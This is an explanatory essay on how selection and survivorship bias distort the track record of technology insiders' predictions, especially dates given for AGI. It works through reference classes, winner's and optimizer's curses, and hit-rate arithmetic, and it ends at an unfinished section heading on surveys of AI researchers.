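# Selection and survivorship bias in the track record of technology insiders' predictions

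## Reference classes and how a record of predictions becomes biased

Technology insiders, the founders, chief executives and chief scientists who build the products they talk about, often predict publicly when a new capability will exist. Heads of AI companies, for example, have given dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system able to do most intellectual work at human level, though definitions differ. Outsiders can do little to check such a date before it arrives, so many judge it by how earlier insiders' predictions turned out. But the predictions they can find are an unrepresentative sample of all those insiders made, which can make insiders look like better or worse forecasters than they were.

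People draw opposite lessons from the surviving predictions. Some conclude that technology builders always promise too early, so we should be skeptical of the dates AI executives give. For example, Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* (2025) notes that when ChatGPT arrived, tech leaders suggested that the next few years would bring incredible advances, and that two years later they were saying the same thing. The journalist Dylan Matthews instead concludes that people who expected fast AI progress have earned some trust. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, he writes that in the summer of 2015 the case for powerful AI had to rest on a priori reasoning and extrapolation, which he thought an unreliable guide to the future. That approach went on to work "shockingly well", and he now gives more weight to the people who used it.

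Both arguments depend on which past predictions are counted. The Axios complaint covers the AI industry's promises since ChatGPT, but after two years, a promise about "the next few years" had hardly come due. Matthews counts one community's forecasts. He concedes that similar speculation by the Extropians, an earlier futurist movement, went badly wrong, and a tally that included both groups would look less impressive. In his favour, he had weighed the AI forecasters' case in 2015, before anyone knew how it would turn out. The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of people. Counting chess, Go and programming contests will show AI arriving sooner than doubters expected, while counting driverless cars and factory work will show a long run of missed dates.

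### Forecasting from past cases

A reference class is the set of past cases whose outcomes a forecaster uses to estimate how a new case will turn out. Reference class forecasting means predicting from the distribution of outcomes in that class instead of from the new case's own details. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977), a report for the US defence research agency, sets out a procedure for doing this. They observed that planners think about the parts of their own project and neglect how long similar projects took, so they underestimate the time theirs will take. A building is finished on time only if no delivery is late, no strike breaks out and the weather holds. Each mishap is unlikely, but the chance of at least one may be substantial.

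In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) describe a team in Israel, which included Kahneman, that was writing a school curriculum on judgement and decision making in 1976. The members wrote down how long they expected to need, and their estimates ranged from 18 to 30 months. Kahneman then asked the team's curriculum expert to recall other teams at the same stage. The expert said that about 40% of them had given up, and that he could think of none among the rest that had finished in under seven years or taken more than ten. The team continued and finished about eight years later. In a later account in McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman attributed the close match between the expert's range and the outcome to luck, and claimed only that a properly chosen reference class shows roughly where the answer lies.

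Kahneman and Lovallo called this the outside view and defined it as focusing on "the statistics of a class of cases chosen to be similar in relevant respects". In *Taboo “Outside View”*, Kokotajlo (2021) quotes this passage and complains that people now use the term for much looser methods.

The 1977 report also has a rule for combining the class with what an expert knows about the particular case. The expert makes an intuitive estimate, then judges how closely such estimates usually track outcomes, expressed as a correlation ρ, and moves the estimate towards the class average:

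corrected estimate = class average + ρ × (intuitive estimate − class average)

In the worked example, a publisher expects a book to sell 12,000 copies, and similar books sell 4,000 on average. The publisher can pick the better seller from a pair of manuscripts 80% of the time, which gives a rough ρ of 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6. The corrected estimate is 8,800.

Suppose the publisher's list of similar books had left out some of the successes, and the true average was 6,000. The corrected estimate should then have been 9,600. The error of 2,000 in the class average moved the forecast by 800, which is 1 − ρ of the error. This fraction grows as the outcome becomes less predictable, so a biased class does the most harm on questions where forecasters have the least other evidence.

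Kahneman and Tversky put the date of an effective cure for leukaemia among problems that are essentially unique, with few or no past cases to consult. The arrival date of AGI may be a problem of that kind, or a harder one. The two also thought it hard to find a reference class for how long a novel product takes to reach the market. Absolute costs have little in common across projects in different technologies, so they suggested comparing percentage overruns, which reflect how realistic the planning was. One can treat promised arrival dates the same way, by comparing how many times longer than promised each technology took rather than the year it arrived.

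### The reference class problem

Even with excellent records, a forecaster has to decide which class of cases to use. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. John Venn discussed it in *The Logic of Chance* in 1866, and Hans Reichenbach took it up in the twentieth century. An aircraft belongs to the class of all aircraft, the class of its own make, and the class of aircraft that one company has flown over the last ten years. These classes have different crash rates, and none is obviously the risk for this aircraft. Reichenbach advised using the narrowest class with reliable statistics. This helps when one class contains another, but not when two classes only overlap, as the make and the company's aircraft do, and the company has flown too few aircraft of that make to give a reliable rate.

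Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that versions of this difficulty arise for all the main interpretations of probability, not only the one that equates probability with frequency.

An AI chief executive's predicted date for AGI can be grouped with researchers' predicted dates for human-level AI, with executives' predicted dates for their own products, or with that executive's earlier predictions. There is no accepted rule for choosing among these reference classes. Kahneman and Tversky describe the trade-off using books as an example. The broadest class gives the best estimate of the distribution of outcomes but may include books too different to compare, while books by the same author are the natural comparison but may not cover the range of possible outcomes. Another drawback of using an executive's own past predictions is that there are few of them.

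Lawyers face the reference class problem whenever a court values a property by the prices of "comparable" ones. Cheng (2009), in *A Practical Solution to the Reference Class Problem*, observes that people can manipulate statistics by choosing a convenient class, and proposes borrowing methods from model selection, the part of statistics that compares rival models on the same data. These methods could also constrain the choice of class for insiders' predictions. But they require sound data, and even a reasonable class can contain a biased set of cases.

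### Six filters

Selection bias is error that arises because the cases an analyst examines differ systematically from the cases they are meant to represent. An organiser commits it by polling the audience at an AGI conference and reporting the result as the opinion of AI researchers. Survivorship bias is selection bias that arises because only the people, firms or technologies that lasted are still visible. If the Israeli team's expert had considered only curricula that reached schools, he would have left out the 40% of teams that gave up, and would have forecast that the team was certain to finish in seven to ten years.

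Survivorship can make insiders look more accurate than they were in the same way. When a company fails, the dates its founder promised tend to drop out of the record, while the founders of surviving companies can still be asked what they foresaw. Predicted dates can also be too early because of a founder's optimism about a project, or because of the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started, which Flyvbjerg (2013) describes in *Delusions of Success*. These causes are separate from survivorship and would affect even a complete record.

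Analysts normally guard against selection bias with a sampling frame, a complete list of the people or documents from which they draw cases, such as a professional society's membership list. No such list exists for insiders' predictions, and a prediction passes through six filters before anyone counts it. A bet between two software entrepreneurs, Ray Kurzweil and Mitch Kapor, illustrates all six. Kapor bet that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029, and Kurzweil bet that one would. In the test, a judge converses by text and tries to tell a machine from a person.

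The first filter is entry into the field, because people who expect little from a technology seldom make a career of it. *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, by AI Impacts, a group that studies when advanced AI might arrive, looks for this effect in the MIRI dataset, a collection of public predictions named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The median AGI researcher was about two decades more optimistic than the median AI researcher outside that subfield. AI Impacts considers the bias probably no larger than this gap, since part of the gap may come from AGI researchers knowing more. The bias would matter little if all groups made equal numbers of predictions, but AI and AGI researchers made 29 of the 41 statements in the dataset since 2000. Selection into the field therefore shifts the predicted dates in the record earlier. As a result, the record will contain more misses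 than a well-informed cross-section of people would have produced if the technology comes slowly, and more hits if it comes quickly.

The second filter is the decision to speak. Someone who expects human-level AI in ten years has an urgent reason to write about it, and publishers have a reason to print it. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* describes ten hypothetical writers of books about the year 2050, each of whom expects AI in a different decade of the century. Only those who expect it before 2050 will mention it, so a collector of predictions will find only early dates even though every writer was candid. Very distant dates sometimes get published too, because a surprising opinion is worth stating. On balance, when progress is slow, the filter makes insiders look less accurate than they were, because the record omits cautious engineers who were right but kept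 quiet.

Kurzweil and Kapor both stated their predictions, but the third filter, recording, left Kapor's out. An earlier version of the MIRI dataset listed their bet only as a prediction by Kurzweil. Kapor had made a reverse prediction, a statement that something will not have happened by a given date, and collectors easily overlook those. Such a list will show only a miss if no machine passes the Turing test by 2029, and only a hit if one does, although one of the two men will be right and the other wrong in either case. The dataset also contained several estimates of 70 years from people who had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The collectors entered the "within 70 years" answers as predictions and ignored the others, so the recorded date came from the question. AI Impacts has since tried to remove these errors. It finds that surveys, which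 largely avoid the filters of speaking and recording, give median dates less than a decade later than public statements do. This very rough estimate suggests a moderate bias.

Memory biases the record in a less predictable direction. Kahneman and Tversky warn that experts who look back on their own judgements may mostly recall surprises, or cases in which a strong first impression proved correct. Such selective recall makes forecasters look better, as does citing the Wright brothers, who are remembered among all those who tried to fly because they succeeded. Conspicuous failures are remembered too. AI Impacts' *Guide to pages on AI timeline predictions* reports that past AI forecasts look fairly similar over time, except for a handful of very early and somewhat optimistic ones, although many people believe that past forecasts were unreasonably optimistic. The similarity does not necessarily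 mean the forecasts were accurate, but it does suggest that a few old predictions affect the reputation of the rest. Unremarkable predictions are the most likely to be forgotten. If a machine first passed the Turing test in 2031, Kurzweil would have been wrong by two years, and neither his admirers nor his critics would have much reason to cite the prediction.

The fifth filter is the choice of which remembered cases to treat as comparable. Lee (2025), in *What if AI timelines are too aggressive?*, likened the mood of the AI industry in January 2025 to that of the self-driving industry in 2018, when Fiat Chrysler announced that Waymo would buy up to 62,000 minivans for its driverless fleet. A reader who wanted to defend Kurzweil's date could choose the game of Go instead. The direction of the bias depends on the opinion of the person choosing, and because that person usually already knows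 how the old cases ended, this filter can distort the record more than any of the others.

The last filter is time. Kurzweil can win the bet on any day before the deadline, but Kapor can win only once it has passed. Counting successes as they happen and failures only at their deadlines will therefore favour people who predict early arrival, as long as many of their deadlines remain open. Counting only predictions whose deadlines have passed tends to do the opposite, because the boldest of the predictions made at any one time have the earliest deadlines. An insider who said 2027 will be judged long before a colleague who said 2040.

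## What selection does to a measured hit rate

How much these filters distort a record depends on a few quantities and can be worked out with simple arithmetic. The record consists of dated claims, which are public statements that a described capability or product will exist by a stated or clearly implied time. Its hit rate is the share of judged claims that came true by their deadline. A claim is pending, and can't yet be judged, until its event occurs or its deadline passes. The numbers in the examples about engineers, founders, compilers and forecasters are invented, but the results of experiments and oil auctions are real.

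### Entry by optimists

Suppose 1,000 equally well-informed engineers study the same evidence about a new technology, and each estimates the year it will arrive. They weigh the evidence differently, so their estimates vary. The estimates follow a normal distribution with a mean of 2045 and a standard deviation s of 10 years, which puts about two thirds of them between 2035 and 2055. Only the 160 engineers with the earliest estimates think the technology is close enough to justify founding a company. The latest estimate in this group is about 2035.

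The founders' average is earlier still:

founders' average = common mean − s × φ(z) / p

Here p is the share of people who become founders, z is the distance from the mean to the cut-off in standard deviations, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at that point. The ratio φ(z) / p is the average distance of the tail's members from the mean, also in standard deviations. With p = 0.16, φ(z) is 0.243 and the ratio is 1.52. On average, the founders therefore expect the technology in 2030, about 15 years earlier than the engineers as a whole do.

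If the technology arrives in 2045, it will exist by the date predicted by half of all the engineers, but by none of the founders' dates. Selection has lowered the hit rate from 50% to 0%, although no founder reasoned worse than the average engineer. If the technology arrives in 2030, the founders' average is exactly right and the average for all the engineers is 15 years late. The larger group still has the higher hit rate, 93% to 58%, because a date that is too late counts as a full hit.

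The gap grows as entry becomes more selective. If half of the engineers founded companies, the founders' forecasts would be 8 years early on average, and if only 1% did, 27 years early. The gap also grows in proportion to s, so it is largest for technologies that informed people disagree about most. An error that all the engineers share shifts the common mean but doesn't change the gap.

Economists call this mechanism the winner's curse when it occurs in auctions. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) traces the idea to Capen, Clapp and Campbell of the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who published it in 1971. Several companies bid for drilling rights that are worth the same to all of them. Their experts' estimates are right on average but vary widely, and the company with the highest estimate tends to win, so the winner has probably overestimated the value of the rights. *I Won the Auction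 but Don't Want the Prize* (Bazerman and Samuelson, 1983) reports auctions in which MBA students bid on jars of coins and other objects, each worth $8. The students underestimated the value on average, at $5.13, yet the average winning bid was $10.01. Overbidding becomes more likely with more uncertainty about the value, which corresponds to a larger s among the engineers, and with more bidders, which corresponds to a smaller p.

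Thaler describes a severe form of the winner's curse, in which the winner loses money, and a mild form, in which the winner earns less than expected. Founders can suffer the mild form too, because a company can become very profitable even if its product arrives ten years late.

Even an insider without rivals faces a similar problem when choosing what to build. Someone who always picks the option with the best estimate should expect disappointment on average, even if each estimate is unbiased. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler called this the optimizer's curse in 2006. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof, which also applies to dates. If a founder picks the product with the earliest estimated date, that date is no later than the estimate for the product that would actually be ready first, and the estimate for that product is right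 on average. The founder's pick cannot be ready before that product. On average, the promised date is therefore too early or, at best, exactly right.

Smith and Winkler's figures indicate how large this error can be. Suppose a founder picks whichever of three products has the earliest estimated date. If all three would take equally long and the estimates have a standard error of 2 years, the promised date is on average 0.85 × 2 = 1.7 years too early. With ten products, it is 3.1 years too early. The error shrinks slowly as the products' true dates move further apart, because the founder picks the fastest product more often. *Correction to “The Optimizer's Curse”* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced figures in which the error shrank too fast. If the three products' true dates are 2 years apart, the promised date is still 1.1 years too early on average, while the original figures implied 0.4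 years.

Neither curse requires wishful thinking. In *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)*, Van den Steen (2004) studies rational agents who start from different beliefs (differing priors). An agent who picks the action he thinks most likely to succeed is more likely to pick one whose chances he has overestimated than one whose chances he has underestimated. The same mechanism leads agents to blame outside causes for failures and credit their own choices for successes. In an earlier working paper, *Skill or Luck?* (Van den Steen, 2002), he argued that such biases hinder learning. If founders resemble his agents, a missed date will change their next prediction less than an onlooker would expect.

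A founder could correct for selection. Smith and Winkler recommend treating estimates as noisy and combining them with a prior expectation, much as Kahneman and Tversky move an estimate towards the class average. If everyone were equally well informed, this correction would move each founder's date all the way to 2045, and a founder who accepted it would have little reason to start the company. The people who do start one have therefore probably not made the correction, or they know more than their peers.

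Experiments suggest that few people, unprompted, allow for the fact that they are more likely to choose an option they have overestimated. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* reports four studies in which students and managers behaved as if unaware of this. Practice may not help much. Thaler describes an exercise in which students offer to buy a company whose shares are worth anything from $0 to $100 to its owner, and 50% more to the buyer. The owner knows the value and accepts any offer that covers it. An offer of $60 succeeds only when the shares are worth $60 or less to the owner, or $30 on average, so the buyer pays $60 for shares worth an average of $45. Every positive offer loses money on average. Of 69 students who played 20 rounds with feedback and real money, five learned to offer a dollar or less, and the founder of a new technology company gets far fewer rounds.

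The evidence from real auctions is more mixed. In one analysis that Thaler reviews, companies lost an average of $192,128 per lease on 1,223 oil and gas leases in the Gulf of Mexico. In another, which used a lower discount rate and different price assumptions, the companies made profits, although 12 of the 18 frequent bidders would have earned more by bidding less.

The calculation changes if founders come from a better-informed group. Suppose engineers inside the leading laboratories have seen results that outsiders have not. Their estimates centre on 2040, which is correct, with a standard deviation of 5 years, while outsiders' estimates centre on 2045. The earliest 16% of the insiders found companies:

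gap between founders and outsiders = d + 1.52 × s(insiders)

where d is the 5 years that the insiders' knowledge accounts for. Selection adds 7.6 years, so the founders expect the technology in about 2032, nearly 13 years before the outsiders do. They are right to expect it earlier but have still overshot. Someone who sees only the gap of 13 years cannot tell how much of it is knowledge. How far real founders' optimism exceeds their peers' is a question for surveys.

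### Unequal recording

Entry affects which claims insiders make. Recording, memory and the choice of comparisons affect which claims reach the person who counts them. Suppose insiders made 100 dated claims, of which 60 missed and 40 hit. A compiler notices half of the misses but only a tenth of the hits, because a broken promise makes a better story. The list will contain 30 misses and 4 hits, so 88% of its entries are misses although the true figure is 60%. If m is the true share of misses, and a miss is k times as likely as a hit to get onto the list, then

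share of misses on the list = k × m / (k × m + 1 − m)

If 60 of 100 claims are misses (m = 0.6) and misses are five times as likely as hits to be listed (k = 5), misses make up 3 / 3.4, or 88%, of the list. If the compiler admired the industry and hits were five times as likely to be listed, misses would make up 23%.

The relation is simpler in odds, the number of misses for every hit. The odds on the list are k times the true odds, here 5 × 1.5 = 7.5. When several filters apply, their factors multiply. If people are also twice as likely to remember a recorded miss as a recorded hit, k rises to 10 and the share of misses to 94%. Survivorship can lower k. If the claims of failed companies vanish, making hits twice as likely to survive as misses, k falls back to 5.

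Collecting more entries does not reduce the error. A list of 3,000 misses and 400 hits has the same 88% miss share as a list of 30 misses and 4 hits, but its size makes the figure look more reliable. A reader cannot calculate the true miss share without knowing k, which is how many times more likely a miss is to be listed than a hit. For either list, the true share would be 88% if k is 1, 60% if k is 5, and 27% if k is 20.

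Some lists contain only misses because their compilers set out to collect failed predictions. Misses then make up 100% of the list, no matter how many other predictions came true. Thirty failed predictions might come from 40 claims, a miss rate of 75%, or from 3,000 claims, a miss rate of 1%. The list shows that at least 30 claims failed, and it may show how late those products were, but it can't be used to calculate a miss rate. Likewise, a list of founders who predicted the future correctly can't be used to calculate a hit rate. Calculating either rate requires a complete set of forecasts, chosen by a rule that ignores outcomes, with hits, misses and open cases all counted.

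### An event that has not happened

Even a complete set can have an uninformative hit rate if all its forecasts are about one event. Imagine that ten people predicted in 1995 when AGI would exist. The first said by 2000, the second by 2005, and so on to the tenth, who said by 2045. In 2026 there is no agreement that AGI has arrived. The six forecasts for 2000 to 2025 have failed and the four for 2030 to 2045 are pending, so the hit rate is 0 of 6.

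Let T be the year in which the event occurs, D the date in a forecast, and t the year of scoring. The forecast is a hit if T ≤ D, but nobody can score it as a hit until the event has happened, which requires T ≤ t. It follows that

hit rate at time t = 0 of all expired forecasts, whenever t < T

The result does not depend on how far away T is. The table shows the scores for four invented arrival dates, and for ten sceptics who made the opposite predictions, that AGI would not exist by 2000, by 2005 and so on.

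| AGI arrives in | Forecasters' hits, scored in 2026 | Forecasters' final hits | Sceptics' hits, scored in 2026 | Sceptics' final hits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0 of 6 | 4 of 10 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 10 |
| 2033 | 0 of 6 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 6 | 7 of 10 |
| 2041 | 0 of 6 | 1 of 10 | 6 of 6 | 9 of 10 |
| 2050 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 10 | 6 of 6 | 10 of 10 |

As of 2026, every AGI forecast whose deadline has passed has failed, and the same will be true on the day before AGI arrives. The sceptics' perfect score is also guaranteed until then. Someone who predicts each January that AGI will not arrive that year will be wrong only in the year it arrives, and will have given no useful warning.

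The six expired forecasts were wrong, but the zero hit rate cannot show that the four pending ones will fail too, because all six failures follow from the single fact that AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025. That fact is still some evidence about the pending forecasts. Suppose a reader in 1995 gave a 5% chance to AGI arriving in each five-year period up to 2045, and 50% to a later date or never. Six periods have now passed without AGI, which leaves 20% for the remaining four and 50% for later or never. Rescaled to total 100%, the chance of AGI by 2045 has fallen from 50% to 29%, while the chance for the next five-year period has risen from 5% to 7%. These figures would be the same if 600 people had named the expired dates instead of six. Neither this calculation nor the hit rate accounts for progress in the meantime, so the hit rate is zero whether the technology is nearly finished or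 has stalled.

The score of zero also depends on the definition of AGI. Under a looser definition, by which AGI arrived in 2024, the forecast for 2025 and the four later ones become hits, and the score changes from 0 of 6 to 5 of 10.

We can sometimes learn more from one person's repeated predictions. Suppose a forecaster said in 2000 that AGI would probably arrive by 2005, said in 2005 that it would probably arrive by 2010, and so on until a fifth prediction failed in 2025. Each time, the forecaster knew that AGI had not yet arrived and still gave it at least a 50% chance of arriving within five years. If those probabilities had been sound, the chance of five failures in a row would have been at most 0.5⁵, or about 3%, so the failures are good evidence that the forecaster was overconfident. Multiplying the probabilities this way would be wrong for the ten people who wrote in 1995, because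 none of them was responding to an earlier failure.

How a forecaster's predicted dates move also matters, and a hit rate doesn't measure it. In 2026, a forecaster who said 2020 in 2010, 2022 in 2015 and 2024 in 2020 has missed three times and has a hit rate of zero, the same as one who said "ten years away" on each occasion. But the first forecaster's predicted wait shrank from ten years to seven and then to four, while the second's stayed at ten.

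Until AGI arrives, a track record of AGI predictions that leaves out pending claims will have a hit rate of zero, because the only claims left are those that have already failed. Counting pending claims as misses adds failures that haven't happened. Statisticians can correct for this by using how long each pending claim has already waited. The problem is smaller for claims about many separate products, because some of those products will already have arrived.

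### Repeated claims

Suppose a founder announces every January for 20 years that a product will go on sale that year, and it never does. A scorecard will show 20 misses. They are overwhelming evidence that the founder's dates for this product were too early, but much weaker evidence about the founder's other products or about other founders, because a single misjudgement may have caused all 20.

Statisticians measure this loss of information with the effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would give an equally precise estimate:

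n(effective) = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of claims and r is the average correlation between pairs of outcomes. The formula comes from the variance of an average. For n independent outcomes, each with variance σ², the average has variance σ² / n. Correlation between each outcome and the n − 1 others multiplies this variance by 1 + (n − 1) × r. Dividing n by the same factor gives the number of independent outcomes whose average would have that variance.

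If r is 0.8, the founder's 20 claims count as 20 / 16.2, or about 1.2 independent cases. If r is 0.5, they count as 1.9. Further claims add almost nothing, because the effective number of cases cannot exceed 1 / r, which is 1.25 when r is 0.8. Twenty independent misses would rule out a true hit rate above 14% at 95% confidence. With 1.2 cases the limit is roughly 91%, so the scorecard would provide almost no evidence about the founder's claims in general.

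Repetition can also dominate a scorecard that covers several people. Suppose ten other founders each made one claim about a different product, and six of the ten came true. Adding the 20 repeated misses gives 6 hits in 30 claims, or 20%. If the repeated claims count as 1.2 cases, the hit rate is 6 out of 11.2, or about 54%. This correction is rough, but the gap between the two rates comes entirely from how often one person repeated a claim.

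Different people's claims can be correlated too. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones. Morrison and Schmittlein (1991), in *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have*, explain the geometry behind this result and say that one more correlated expert usually adds "very little". If ten AI executives read the same papers and extrapolate the same trends, their predictions might have a correlation of r = 0.6, which would make their ten dates equivalent to about 1.6 independent opinions.

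These values of r are guesses. An analyst could not estimate r from the founder's 20 claims, because all of them had the same outcome. The analyst would need results for several people and several products, to compare how often two claims about the same product have the same outcome with how often two claims about different products do.

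## Why founders and AI researchers are more optimistic than their peers

In the example of the 1,000 engineers, the founders' dates were too early because only the most optimistic engineers started companies. Researchers have tested whether optimists enter more often, using experiments on market entry, surveys of business owners and comparisons between groups of AI researchers. The experiments give the cleanest evidence, although they are the furthest from AI.

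### Experiments on market entry

Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, had groups of students play a game in which each student privately decided whether to enter a market. The experimenters announced how many entrants the market could support, and ranked everyone who entered. The highest-ranked entrants, up to that number, shared $50, with larger shares for higher ranks. Every other entrant lost $10, and students who stayed out neither won nor lost. If five too many entered, their losses totaled $50 and the entrants as a group made nothing.

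A random draw decided the ranks in half of the rounds, and skill decided them in the rest. Skill was measured by puzzles or a trivia quiz that the students took only after making all their entry decisions. The same students played both kinds of round, so a general taste for gambling can't explain a difference between them. Some students signed up without knowing that skill would matter, while others volunteered after learning that their knowledge of trivia would affect their earnings.

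More students entered when ranks depended on skill than when they were random. Entrants as a group usually made money in the random rounds and less in the skill rounds. Among students who had volunteered knowing that skill would matter, entrants lost money on average in the skill rounds. Most entrants expected the group to lose money but expected to make a profit themselves, so they had not simply failed to foresee how many others would enter.

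Camerer and Lovallo call the volunteers' mistake reference group neglect. People who are good at trivia sign up for a trivia contest, but they forget that the other contestants signed up for the same reason. Founders may make the same mistake, since their profits depend on beating rivals who also thought themselves good enough to enter. But the students were judging their rank, and a founder can overrate her company's chance of winning and still have a sound view of when the technology will arrive. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the dates executives give for their own products than about the dates they give for AGI built by anyone.

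The result may also depend on how hard the task is. Later market-entry experiments found too many entrants when the task was easy and fewer when it was difficult, because people tend to rank themselves above others at easy tasks and below them at hard ones. Building AGI is hard, so the excess entry found with easy tasks may not apply to it. Some economists also doubt that overconfidence drives the extra entry. They suggest that people like betting on their own competence even if they don't overrate it, so they could be keen to enter without being optimistic.

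### How founders rate their own chances

Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, surveyed 2,994 members of an American small-business federation in the spring of 1985, all of whom had become owners in 1984 or 1985. The owners rated the odds that their own business would succeed, and the odds for "any business like yours", on a scale from 0 to 10 chances in 10.

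| | Own business | Any similar business |
|---|---|---|
| Mean odds | 8.1 in 10 | 5.9 in 10 |
| Owners who gave odds of 7 in 10 or better | 81% | 39% |
| Owners who gave odds of 10 in 10 | 33% | 11% |

About 68% of the owners gave their own business better odds than similar ones, and 5% gave it worse odds. The odds they gave similar businesses were also high, given that 50% to 71% of businesses in the earlier studies Cooper and colleagues reviewed had closed or changed hands after five years. The owners were therefore somewhat optimistic about their type of business and much more optimistic about their own.

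Any one owner may have had good reasons for confidence, but thousands of owners can't all have above-average prospects, so we can detect overoptimism from the comparison without waiting to see which businesses fail. Part of the gap may be justified, because the median owner had been in business for 12 months and owners who had already closed were missing from the sample. The remaining businesses probably did have better odds than a typical new one. But survivorship is unlikely to explain why a third of the owners were certain of success.

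Someone could similarly ask AI executives when their own company will reach a certain capability and when a typical competitor will. If nearly all of them gave their own company the earlier date, at least some of those dates would have to be wrong, whereas a single predicted date for AGI can't be checked this way.

The owners' optimism also had little to do with their qualifications. Cooper and colleagues took nine characteristics that earlier research had linked to success, such as education, business experience, number of partners and starting capital. Together these explained about 1% of the variation in the odds of success that owners gave themselves, and poorly prepared owners were just as optimistic as well-prepared ones. The measures were crude, and a third of the owners gave themselves the highest possible odds, which left limited variation to explain. Still, any private knowledge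 the owners had of their prospects was mostly unrelated to these characteristics.

It is less clear that optimism led these people to start businesses. Psychologists have found that people exaggerate the merits of an option after choosing it, a tendency called post-decisional bolstering. Cooper and colleagues questioned people who had already started their businesses, and think bolstering helps explain the owners' extreme optimism. Predictions that founders made before starting their companies should be free of this excess optimism if bolstering is the cause, but will already be too optimistic if optimists are more likely to become founders.

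A measure of optimism unrelated to the business would help distinguish these explanations. Puri and Robinson (2007), in *Optimism and Economic Choice*, compared people's own estimates of their life expectancy with estimates based on mortality tables. If researchers took such a measure before people chose a career, they could see whether future founders were already unusually optimistic.

Nearly half of the businesses in the 1985 survey were in retail, and about 30% of the owners had bought an existing business. Cooper and colleagues note that high-technology companies seemed to survive much more often than other new businesses, so a technology founder who gave the same odds would be less unrealistic. The survey is better evidence that new owners rank themselves above their peers than of how much technology founders overestimate their chances.

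### Analysts who stop covering a company

Pessimists can also disappear from the record after entering the field, if they stop making forecasts. Stock analysts are a good group for studying this because databases log their forecasts and companies later publish their actual earnings. The standard work is McNichols and O'Brien's *Self-selection and analyst coverage* (1997). Stanford Graduate School of Business' *The Trouble with Good News* (1997) describes their data, which covered 3,774 companies and 523 analysts at 129 brokerage firms.

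McNichols and O'Brien found that analysts tended to start covering a company when their information about it was favourable and to drop it when the information turned bad. An analyst's last report therefore rarely contained the bad news that led the analyst to drop the company. Analysts were also slower to publish the bad news they did report, with a median interval of 98 days between upgrades of a stock and 127 days between downgrades.

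The visible forecasts were thus more favourable than the opinions of all the analysts who had looked at a company. But the new recommendations were useful despite this selection, because the analysts' choices of which companies to cover contained information about future profitability. Companies that analysts had just added went on to earn a higher return on equity than companies they already covered. Companies they dropped earned less, and those that none of the analysts covered earned less still.

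Scherbina (2002), in *Why the Stock Market May Underweight Bad News*, also reports McNichols and O'Brien's finding that earnings forecasts for newly added companies were less inflated than the last forecasts for companies that analysts went on to drop. The analysts' enthusiasm for new companies was therefore not just deliberate exaggeration. If technology insiders' predictions follow the same pattern, the last date someone predicts before dropping the subject may need more correction than the first.

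Analysts have reasons to keep a low forecast to themselves. Their employers want investment banking business from the companies they cover, and the analysts rely on those companies' managers for information. Scherbina cites a 2001 press report that AOL stopped returning the calls of two prominent Merrill Lynch analysts after they downgraded its stock. Analysts who publish inflated forecasts instead damage their reputations, so silence is often the safest choice. An employee of an AI company who doubts the chief executive's predicted date may also decide that silence is safest.

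In Scherbina's model of this behaviour, analysts share some public information about a company's earnings, and each also receives a private signal that is right on average but contains random error. Analysts whose estimates fall below a critical value don't publish them, so the average published forecast is too high. If analysts consider their private signals precise compared with the public information, their estimates move further from the consensus and more fall below the critical value. Wider disagreement should therefore go with a more inflated average. As the year passes, private signals become public, disagreement narrows and the average should fall towards the truth.

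To check this, Scherbina sorted stocks into five groups by how much analysts disagreed at the start of each forecasting year, using data from 1983 to 2000. The stocks with the most disagreement had the most inflated average forecasts, and those forecasts also fell furthest during the year. Analysts disagreed more about small companies, about which less is known, but forecasts fell further where disagreement was greater among companies of every size. This pattern is consistent with pessimistic analysts staying silent but doesn't prove it, since analysts may also be more optimistic when the evidence is unclear.

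Insiders disagree very widely about when AGI will arrive, so the average published date could be considerably distorted if some of them don't publish forecasts. This distortion is much harder to measure than it was for stocks. A database shows when an analyst stops covering a company, and the company reports its earnings whether or not anyone forecast them. There is no comparable record of AI insiders who once gave dates and then stopped.

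### AGI researchers and other AI researchers

AI Impacts bases its case for selection bias on the idea that a person's view of when human-level AI will arrive depends partly on knowledge of the field and partly on other things, such as general optimism and an understanding of how technology has developed. People who are optimistic for these other reasons seem more likely to become AI researchers, and the most optimistic of those are more likely to work on AGI. The argument applies only to predictions based on personal judgement. Explicit calculations that others can check would be less affected, but few AI predictions are of that kind.

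*Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* (Grace, 2015) compares predictions in the MIRI dataset made since 2000 by 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, 6 futurists and 6 other people. The median AGI researcher expected human-level AI to arrive 18 years earlier than the median AI researcher did. The medians of all four groups spanned seventy years, mostly because of the six people in the last group.

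About 85% of the AGI researchers, presumably 11 of the 13, were more optimistic than the median AI researcher. If both groups had held the same range of views, a split at least that lopsided would have occurred by chance roughly 3% to 6% of the time. The groups therefore probably differ, but the samples are so small that the true difference could be well above or below 18 years.

One of Grace's colleagues sorted people into groups based on his knowledge of the field and some web searches. He didn't think he had looked at their predicted dates first, but he probably knew some of them already. If he was more inclined to label someone an AGI researcher because that person expected AGI soon, his sorting would have produced part of the gap.

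The split also shows that people don't have to be optimistic to enter the subfield. In the earlier example, every founder predicted an earlier date than every engineer who stayed out, but about two of the 13 real AGI researchers expected human-level AI later than the median AI researcher. Other factors, such as interest in the problem or available jobs, must also have led people into the subfield, and these would weaken the effect of selection.

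### Who answers a survey of AI researchers

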